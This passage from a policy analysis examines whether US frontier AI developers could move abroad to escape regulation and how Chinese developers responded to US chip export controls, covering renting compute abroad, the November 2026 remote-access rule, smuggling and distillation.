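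**Legal powers.** Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them, but the current controls require a licence only for restricted destinations and customers. Companies can generally send chips to Britain or Canada without a licence. To stop such exports, the president would have to tighten the controls, which Redwood argues he could do at will.

The second power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood thinks this would cover the loss of frontier AI to another country, and that almost any relocation would involve such a transaction. The government could then stop transfers of money and model weights as well as chips, and people who defied it could go to prison.

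A company could challenge these orders in court. Redwood considers the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs irrelevant, because tariffs are taxes and an order blocking a transaction is not. But IEEPA does not let the president restrict the export of "informational materials", and federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights are information too, although no court appears to have decided this. It could also argue that a US company's wish to leave is not a threat from abroad, which IEEPA requires.

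Restrictions on moving chips would be harder to challenge in court, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Delay also favours the government, since a developer that spent a year in court without being able to move its chips could win the case and still fall far behind its competitors.

Leicht's figures show how little computing power Europe could offer Anthropic to replace what it would leave behind. Anthropic expected about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from a single project, while the EU's entire public supercomputing programme had roughly 57,000 AI chips. The EU's planned "AI gigafactories" will not operate before 2028. A LessWrong participant cited figures from the data company Crunchbase that put venture capital investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Leicht adds that moving would disrupt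 Anthropic's plans to go public before OpenAI.

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that the location of today's chips will not matter in two years because developers will need new ones by then. Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, the participant added. But those factories depend on American equipment and software, and Redwood expects the US government to use this dependence to make manufacturers stop supplying the company.

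Chips already abroad would therefore give a developer only temporary independence. Suppose it keeps enough of them for one frontier training run, and the compute used in frontier runs keeps growing 4.5-fold a year, as it did up to 2024. After two years, its chips could supply only about a twentieth of the compute for a frontier run in the same time.

**Political will.** In early 2026 the Defense Department ended its work with Anthropic after the company refused to drop its objections to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. AP reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, under a law meant for foreign threats that no administration had used against a US company. A government that reacts this way to a contract dispute would probably react at least as strongly if a developer moved abroad. But courts can restrain it, and by April an injunction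 was blocking the designation, according to AInauten's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*.

LessWrong users pointed out that the same administration had allowed chip sales to China. Redwood's author accepted this as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than the essay assumes. But chip sales earn money for American companies, and the government can stop them later, whereas it would struggle to bring back a company that had left.

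Together, these points make a sudden, complete departure very unlikely. No US frontier developer appears to have tried to leave, so nobody can test this prediction directly.

### Gradual moves and the half-at-home rule

The argument is weaker against gradual moves. Redwood expects a "substantial backlash" if a company slowly shifted its employees and data centres abroad, but each step could look like ordinary expansion. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) reported that British officials drew up proposals after the Anthropic dispute, ranging from a larger London office to a second stock-market listing. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reported that the prime minister's office supported the effort.

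Leicht recommends this approach to US allies. They could offer government contracts, investment from pension funds, lower taxes, quick permits for data centres and copyright rules at least as liberal as America's. He wants a "sizeable minority" of US developers' computing power to end up in allied democracies, and advises governments to coordinate with Washington and present the plan as investment in American companies. A developer that expanded abroad like this would remain American and subject to US law, but it would have less to lose if it later left.

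In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that could limit such shifts, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, also called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it was partly meant to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes limits on how many chips a company could deploy in each country, some set as fixed numbers and others as shares of the company's total.

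The rule required US companies that obtained "universal validated end-user" status to keep at least half of their compute in the United States. This status let trusted companies build data centres in much of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. Redwood's summary of the rule omits that the requirement applied only to companies with this status.

Suppose such a company had 600,000 chips at home and 500,000 equally powerful ones abroad. It could build another 100,000 abroad and still comply. But if it moved 100,000 from home to a foreign site, its domestic share would fall from 55% to 45% and break the rule. The rule therefore allowed foreign expansion as long as the company also grew at home.

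The Commerce Department had not formally rescinded this rule by mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, although people often call it "rescinded". In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the original rule was still legally in effect.

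A LessWrong participant doubted Redwood's claim that taking model weights abroad would be illegal, because the weights did not seem to be under export control. That was right in practice, but the AI Diffusion Rule formally controls some weights. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists a control on weights among the rule's additions, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes that control as covering only certain advanced models whose weights are not public. Pillsbury notes that the government has five years to act on export violations, so a developer that moved its weights today could face a penalty under a later administration, unless one of the rule's exceptions covered the transfer.

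### Relocation as a threat

A developer can also benefit without moving if lawmakers weaken a rule because they fear the developer will leave. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and in 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice.

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters. Moving its headquarters would not exempt a developer from such a rule, so a credible threat to leave would have to include giving up its Californian customers.

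Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects other warnings. OpenAI told the US government that "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies choose countries for their lighter rules, would push AI development to places with little oversight. In a British consultation on copyright, OpenAI said that companies decide where to train based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Anthropic warned that US developers might have to relocate overseas because of a shortage of energy, rather than because of safety rules.

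Abiri replies that regulation is a smaller burden than these warnings imply and that good rules can speed up development. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The supposed havens also have rules. China requires security assessments for public AI services, and one assessment reportedly delayed the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can be very expensive, citing US banking regulation after the financial crisis.

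Much of this evidence comes from other industries, and it concerns innovation more than relocation. Rules could leave total innovation unchanged and still affect where a company builds its next data centre. But the evidence for the warnings is no better. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Considering a move doesn't commit a founder to anything, and founders who want lighter rules have a reason to say they are considering one.

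A threat to leave can work even if lawmakers doubt it. Suppose a government values a rule at $200 million a year and a developer's presence at $5 billion. If it cares only about these amounts, it will drop the rule when it believes the rule raises the chance of departure by more than four percentage points. Redwood's argument implies that US companies have little real ability to leave the country, so federal lawmakers can discount such threats. State lawmakers can't discount them as easily, because a company can move from California to Texas without exporting anything.

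### AI products withheld from the EU

Developers have withheld products from Europe more readily than they have moved their operations. The table lists some well-known cases.

| Product | What the company did | Reason | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy in March 2023 | An order from Italy's data protection authority | Returned in April 2023 with new privacy information and age checks |
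| Google Bard | Google left the EU out of its wider launch in May 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information | July 2023 |
| Meta AI | Meta paused the European launch in June 2024 | Ireland's regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts | A limited version in March 2025 |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple announced in June 2024 that it would delay the features in the EU | Requirements to work with rivals' products under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law | On iPhones and iPads in spring 2025 |
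| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold them from the EU | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment, mainly data protection | Meta's licence for Llama 4, in April 2025, still excluded companies based in the EU |

None of these companies blamed a compute threshold, and all five cases began before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Meta's choices suggest that compute was not the obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B, a text model it released in Europe in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. The image models it withheld two months later were much smaller.

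Four of the five products reached the EU within about ten months. A delay costs much less than leaving a market, and it gives the company time to negotiate with regulators or change the product. Suppose a new assistant would earn $100 million a year in profit in Europe, and launching it immediately carries a 5% risk of the maximum fine under EU data protection law, which is 4% of worldwide turnover. For the developer with $30 billion in turnover, the expected fine is $60 million. Waiting six months to remove that risk would cost $50 million, so it is better than launching immediately, but waiting a year would cost $100 million, which is more than the expected fine.

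Apple and Meta had an interest in blaming the rules in their explanations, because both were in disputes with the European Commission at the time and a missing feature could turn European customers against the rules. Companies also launch products in stages for ordinary reasons, such as translation or limited computing capacity. But the Italian case is clear, because OpenAI withdrew an existing product immediately after an order and restored it when the authority accepted its changes.

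Withholding a product from a market does not necessarily change how the developer trains it. Apple and Meta kept developing their models for other markets, so European users lost access while the risks to the rest of the world stayed the same.

### Evidence from token sales

There are too few frontier developers for a statistical study of whether regulation makes them move, but cryptocurrency companies provide a larger sample. In an initial coin offering, a company raises money by selling digital tokens to investors. In July 2017 a US Securities and Exchange Commission report on one such project, the DAO, made clear that securities law could apply to many of these sales.

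In *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026) examined whether offerings then shifted to Europe. They counted the offerings in eight world regions each month from January 2014 to December 2021. They then compared the change in Europe with the change elsewhere, using a statistical model that removed permanent differences between regions and worldwide monthly changes, such as the boom of 2017 and 2018.

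Europe went from an average of 2.6 offerings a month before the report to 18.7 afterwards. The other regions went from an average of 0.5 each to 2.7. Europe's increase was therefore larger by

(18.7 − 2.6) − (2.7 − 0.5) = 13.9 offerings a month

The gap opened soon after July 2017 and lasted. When Sharma and colleagues excluded popular locations such as Switzerland, Malta and the United Kingdom, the estimate fell to 5.7 but remained statistically significant. When they treated each of the other regions as if it were Europe, the largest estimate was 4.4, for Asia.

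The figure of 13.9 makes the shift look larger than it was. Europe already had far more offerings than the average region, so it would have gained more than the others even if every region had grown at the same rate. Offerings grew about 7.2-fold in Europe and 5.4-fold in the rest of the world, which raised Europe's share of the total from 43% to 50%.

The estimate for North America was slightly positive, but its offerings should have fallen compared with other regions if companies had simply left for Europe. New companies may have chosen Europe from the start, or Europe may have attracted them for reasons unrelated to US enforcement. Sharma and colleagues avoid strong causal claims and note that other changes in the market could explain the timing.

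Even if US enforcement caused the whole shift, AI developers would probably move less. A token issuer could sell to investors worldwide with little help from local banks, and could move by doing little more than registering a company in another country. The study usually recorded an issuer's legal address, so some of the companies it counted as moving may have kept their staff where they were. A frontier developer can also register a company abroad, but to move its training it needs data centres, electricity and chips, and the US government can interrupt the supply of chips.

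Small companies that adapt existing models are more like token issuers, because they can rent computing power over a network and register almost anywhere. They could move most easily, but they usually have the least reason to, because few of them train with enough compute to cross a threshold.

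## How Chinese developers responded to US chip controls

Chip supply limits any frontier developer that wants to move its training abroad. It has been the main constraint on Chinese developers since October 2022, when the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Their response since then is the fullest record of how companies react to a compute rule. They have bought weaker chips that the rules allowed, rented powerful ones in other countries, turned to Chinese chips and learned to train with less compute. Smugglers have also brought controlled chips into China.

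Complying with these controls is much harder on a developer than complying with the AI Act or SB 53, because filing a report isn't enough to get the chips. The supplier needs a licence, and for most of the period US officials refused licences by default, so the controls are closer to a ban than to a reporting duty.

### Four years of changing limits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia soon offered the whole Chinese market chips that stayed below the second limit, first the A800 and later the H800. These exchanged data more slowly than its A100 and H100 but kept most of their computing speed. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the limit on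 data exchange, so the controls covered these chips too. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20.

| Date | US action | Main lawful options left to a Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced chips for China | Buy the A800 or H800; rent stronger chips abroad |
| November 2023 | Tighter limits take effect; suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere | Buy the H20; rent abroad |
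| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing; BIS announces in May that it will not enforce it | Much the same |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence; in July the government says it will grant licences | Rent abroad; use Chinese chips |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review licences for the H200 and weaker chips case by case | Buy H200s if BIS grants a licence; rent abroad |
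| November 2026 | Suppliers need a licence for data centres that provide large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Buy licensed or weaker chips; rent small amounts; use Chinese chips |

Some changes loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that export licenses would be refused for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The November 2026 rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, which therefore no longer applies to US developers that send their weights abroad.

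### Why renting abroad was lawful

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys 5,000 Nvidia chips and installs them in Johor, the state next to Singapore. A developer in Hangzhou sends its training data over a network, trains a model on the chips and downloads it. The chips never leave Malaysia, and the Malaysian company still owns them.

US export controls applied to goods, software and technology, and BIS did not count computing power as any of these. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS published an opinion to this effect in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014. A data centre could therefore rent computing power to customers in a country even if shipping the chips there required a licence. Customers who rented legally avoided the controls, because no rule applied to renting.

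Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent, even if its data centre is in another country. Some exporters thought this requirement had lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, but BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it still applied. The Hangzhou developer's Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent the 5,000 chips, but selling them to it required a licence. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

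Renting is harder to distinguish from buying when a Chinese company finances a local firm that buys chips and runs them only for the Chinese company. Formally this is a rental, but BIS could argue that the supplier sent the chips to the local firm on the Chinese company's behalf. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. Some past rentals may therefore be disputed in court.

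US lawmakers generally treated renting as a gap in the law. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to close it, told Congress that physical export controls did not apply to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. The bill would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

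### Who rented and how much

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, are the best-known Chinese developers to train models abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that both were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres.

ByteDance's demand supports much of Southeast Asia's data centre industry. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, finds that two operators, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators and are tied to China mainly through ByteDance. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly to finance data centres in the region. This was 64% of the loan, implying a total of almost $30 billion.

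The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes business filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had financed Speedmatrix. This resembles the unclear case above, although neither report establishes that Alibaba broke the law.

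Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Chinese companies rent 23% of their total computing power abroad in 2026 and could rent 32% by 2027. About two-thirds of this rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, so the region would provide roughly 15% of China's computing power. Chinese developers would need about 30% more computing power at home (23 divided by 77) to replace everything they rent abroad, or 47% more at the 2027 share.

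The dependence is greater for the region's data centres. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of operating capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, and more than 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. The 32% figure counts only known owners and tenants. It would rise to 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese, which is an upper limit rather than a likely value. These figures cover all data centre capacity, so they do not show how many AI chips Chinese companies used.

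### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the remote access rule (RIN 0694-AK50), an unusual arrangement for an export control. The rule followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers. US officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, but the company denies diverting chips illegally.

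BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, creates two main licence requirements.

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers data centres worldwide, including in Europe and Japan. It does not appear to cover renting chips inside the United States, because it applies only to exports and to transfers within a foreign country.

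"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by current standards. At 40% of top speed, it would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for a single model. Without a licence, a developer could still rent enough chips to adapt an existing model or run experiments, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule counts data centres linked to share work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a networked cluster among several buildings.

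Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that this exception depends on monthly reports.

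Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Johor without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one. But the exception does not affect the first requirement, so Microsoft's chips would still need a licence if the data centre provided Alibaba with more than the threshold amount of compute.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media, are exempt from the data centre requirement. The exemption could help ByteDance, whose apps depend on these systems. It also makes the requirement harder to enforce, because chips used to rank videos can also train language models.

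The rule sets different start dates for different duties, so news reports that described it as immediate and those that emphasised a 90-day period are both partly right.

| Duty | When it begins |
|---|---|
| Licence for new chips sent to a data centre that provides more than the threshold amount of compute to Chinese companies | 19 November 2026 |
| Licence when chips already abroad are newly put to this use | 19 November 2026 |
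| Licence for shipments to the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Shipments already on their way | Some may continue for 30 days, until about 19 December 2026 |
| Licence for data centres that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies | Within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |

The 90-day period lets existing services continue but does not cover new shipments. A Malaysian data centre that has served ByteDance since 2025 can keep its current chips running until February, but its supplier already needs a licence to send it more.

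According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that miss the deadline would "face future export restrictions". BIS chose this threat for chips that had already been delivered, since there was no new export to prohibit. The threat could work because an operator that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers of every nationality. It is weaker against an operator that already has enough chips for a few years or plans to close once its Chinese contracts end.

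BIS also threatens governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

### The rush before the rule and its first effects

Like a company that relocates, a developer that rents compute abroad risks the government extending its rule. For several years that risk seemed low enough to accept. It rose quickly in November 2026, and Chinese companies reacted before the government did.

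Nvidia acted first, telling cloud providers abroad to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider that earns $80 million from Chinese customers and $20 million from others would have to cut its Chinese revenue to about $19 million unless it found new customers outside China. A supplier can impose such a condition without legislation or public consultation, and a provider that depends on its chips has little choice but to accept.

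On 12 November, AsiaOne published a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad. A major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to secure capacity, other companies had contacted data centre operators, and smaller developers were considering approaching large providers in Southeast Asia. The companies feared that the scandal over Huang would help the remote access bill pass the Senate. The report relies on three unnamed people and does not state how much capacity the companies sought or obtained.

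Rushing to reserve chips made sense if a new rule was likely to spare existing contracts. BIS's guidance in May had set a precedent by letting data centre operators keep using the chips they already had until further notice. But under the November rule, a contract signed in the second week of November for more than the threshold amount provides only about three months of computing time unless BIS grants a licence.

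After the rule appeared, Alibaba said it could affect some of its global data centre plans, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent also warned of delays and possible cuts to its expansion.

The most specific forecast is for Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. If release time were inversely proportional to available compute, Moonshot would be getting at least half of its compute abroad, about twice the national average. The true share could be higher because releases involve other steps besides training. The forecast also depends on a complete loss of access, which BIS could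 prevent by granting licences.

Data centre operators in Malaysia felt the effects within days. Operators in Asia started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the Malaysian government prepared to alert data centres about companies on US blacklists. The price of renting Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips, fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index reported by The Business Times. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving the market, although rental prices also fall for other reasons, such as the arrival of new chips.

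Garcia Herrero expects Chinese-linked operators to suffer most, because their main tenants now need licences and they cannot use the exception for American companies. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators in the region and are considering selling them, but buyers may now offer less. Banks are also exposed, because data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023. Local banks provided the largest known share, at 31%.

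These losses fall mostly on companies that did not break any rules. They also give Malaysia and Singapore a reason to ask the US government for licences or exemptions. American cloud companies could gain from the same rule by taking over the space that Chinese tenants leave.

### Smuggled chips

The main form of evasion under the export controls is diversion, usually by traders or intermediaries. An AI developer may be the final customer without having arranged the shipment, and may not know where its provider's chips came from, so it is hard to tell how much of the smuggling is a response by developers.

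Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled into China are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported a month later that at least $1 billion worth of controlled Nvidia chips had entered China in three months.

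In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to AsiaOne, prosecutors said that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025 and that a "substantial portion" went to China. No court has convicted the defendants.

At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips. If half went to China, this scheme alone would have supplied about 16,000 a year. If the allegations and these assumptions are correct, the lowest estimate for 2024 is too low.

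Other cases have been smaller. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators discover, so a rise in cases could mean more smuggling or better enforcement.

Investigations can take a long time. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation, which was still open in mid-November 2026. A frontier developer could have trained several generations of models in that time.

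Smuggled chips can reach buyers that would never get a licence. AsiaOne reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October 2026 even though it was on a US export blacklist.

### What a price premium measures

Smuggled chips usually cost more than the same chips on the open market. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that traders in China were selling racks of eight B200 chips for up to about $489,000, roughly 50% more than similar products cost in the United States. That implies a US price of about $326,000 and a premium of about $163,000 per rack, or about $20,000 per chip.

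The premium indicates what a buyer will pay to escape the rule. Someone who pays an extra $20,000 must expect to gain somewhat more than that compared with the best alternative, because the buyer also gives up the manufacturer's warranty and risks losing the chip.

A rule against renting chips abroad can make smuggling more profitable, because the extra cost of a Chinese developer's best alternative limits how much it will pay above the lawful price for a smuggled chip. Suppose that renting a chip abroad costs $25,000 more over the chip's life than buying one at the lawful price. The developer will then pay a smuggler a premium of at most $25,000. If a new rule stops the rentals and the next best alternative, using Chinese chips, costs an extra $60,000, the developer may pay a premium of up to $60,000.

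The seller's side follows the deterrence condition. In a simplified example, a smuggler buys a server for $330,000, spends $40,000 on other costs and sells it in China for $490,000, for a profit of $120,000. If caught, the smuggler loses the $370,000 and pays a civil penalty of twice the purchase price, or $660,000, for a total loss of $1.03 million. Smuggling is profitable on average if the detection probability is below about 10%. If the price in China doubles to $980,000, the profit rises to $610,000 and smuggling is profitable up to a probability of about 37%. (The example ignores prison, which may be the stronger deterrent for individuals.)

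A rising premium on smuggled chips does not by itself show that a crackdown has worked, because a government could cause it either by arresting smugglers or by closing lawful routes. If the quantity of smuggled chips falls as the premium rises, enforcement is probably restricting supply, but if the quantity rises too, demand has grown. Quantities are much harder to observe than prices.

Reports of black market prices conflict. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives $2.8 million as the price of a B300 rack in November 2026, while the headline of Udinmwen's article calls the same amount a markup. If $2.8 million is the full price, the premium would be 40% over a lawful price of $2 million, or 180% over a lawful price of $1 million.

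Black market prices for the B300 rose in China during the same weeks that rental prices elsewhere fell slightly. A barrier between the two markets would have this effect, because it would leave too few chips in China and too few customers elsewhere. AsiaOne also reports that traders in China were stockpiling restricted chips because they expected a crackdown, which would have raised prices even before the rule reduced supply.

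### Chinese chips, cheaper training and distillation

Developers can also reduce their need for American chips. None of the three main ways of doing this breaks the export controls.

The most direct response is to buy Chinese chips. By Garcia Herrero's figures, the Ascend 950DT from Huawei and the Siyuan 590 from Cambricon deliver only about 25% to 45% of the performance of an H100. A developer would need 2.2 to 4 of them to replace one H100, or 220,000 to 400,000 to replace a cluster of 100,000 H100s, along with more electricity and networking equipment. The H100 dates from 2022, and the gap with Nvidia's newest chips is wider.

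Chinese chip designers also struggle to get enough chips made, because they depend largely on the manufacturer SMIC, whose limited capacity must also supply makers of phones and cars. The November rule makes it harder for the designers to use foreign factories, because it leaves manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung fewer ways to show that a chip for a Chinese designer needs no licence. The Chinese government wants companies to rely less on American chips, but if it pushes them too fast, their models may fall further behind.

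Training more efficiently has produced better results so far. In 2024, DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens using H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first set of controls. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the usual formula, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, although V3 matched or beat that model on many tests.

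Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. According to The Business Times, the company built it on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion parameters.

It is hard to know how much of this progress the controls caused. Any developer gains by using less compute, and American companies have improved their algorithms too, as Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models show. When DeepSeek publishes a method, its American competitors can use it on far larger clusters. Efficiency therefore helps Chinese developers reach a given level of ability, but it narrows their gap with American developers only if their efficiency improves faster.

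Distillation means training a model on answers from a more capable one. It is a form of model reuse, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimated can cut the compute needed for training by a factor of up to about ten. Chip controls do not prevent distillation because a developer needs only access to the stronger model's answers, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models to build competing ones.

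The Business Times reports that those companies' safeguards have become more effective and have slowed Chinese development. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that the safeguards were partly responsible and that the new chip rule could delay the launch from the end of the year until early 2027 or later.

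The two measures probably reinforce each other. A developer that can no longer save compute by learning from American models needs more of it, just as the rule makes compute harder to rent. This makes it hard to attribute a delay to either one. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule had been in force for only a week, so the rule can't explain why Z.AI missed its November date.

### Did the controls slow developers or redirect them?

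Some evidence suggests that the controls have held Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. Buyers have paid large premiums for smuggled chips, which they would not do if legal alternatives were as good. Moonshot expects its releases to take twice as long without overseas compute, and Z.AI expects a further delay.

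On the other reading, the controls mostly changed where developers got their compute and how they used it. Chinese companies moved training to Malaysia and financed data centres there, and more of them bought from Chinese chipmakers. They kept releasing models that competed with American ones at a lower cost. A 23% share of compute rented abroad is hard to explain without the controls, because companies in most industries prefer to keep such important equipment close to home.

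US chip controls can reduce a Chinese developer's total compute even if it replaces some of what it lost. Suppose a developer would have had 100 units of compute without the controls. The controls take away 50, but it obtains 20 by renting abroad, 10 from Chinese chips and 5 from smuggled ones. The controls have then redirected 35 units and removed 15. The developer also pays more for the 35, so it has less money for staff and experiments. Someone who looks only at its Malaysian data centre will conclude that the controls failed, even though the developer has 15% less compute than it would have had without them.

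Nobody can reliably calculate how much the controls reduced Chinese developers' supply of chips, because nobody knows how many they would have bought without controls and the estimates of smuggling are too wide. Much of the evidence for delay consists of forecasts by unnamed people about a rule that was only days old. Chinese companies may exaggerate the damage to win concessions in trade talks or play it down to reassure investors.

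The evidence for redirection is stronger for the period up to November 2026, because the data centres, loans and competitive models all exist. But the controls in that period left renting open. The United States has since restricted renting, the largest lawful substitute, so developers' past success at finding alternatives is a poor guide to what they can do next. Chinese chips cannot fill the gap immediately, and smugglers would have to bring in far more chips than their recent estimated volumes to replace nearly a quarter of the country's compute.

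The result also depends on how many licences BIS grants. President Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, so diplomacy could affect licences too. Garcia Herrero expects much to depend on talks before the trade truce between the two countries ends on 10 January 2027, five weeks before data centres with existing Chinese customers must have their licences. Rental prices, Malaysian server imports and cancelled leases should show by then whether Chinese developers are leaving.

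## Splitting one training run across sites and countries

Several large developers already train a single model on chips at more than one site, mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Splitting training this way can weaken a rule that applies to each site separately. It is technically demanding because the sites have to exchange results over a network throughout the run.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

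At each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a change for every parameter. This set of changes is called the gradient. In data-parallel training, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so their copies stay identical.

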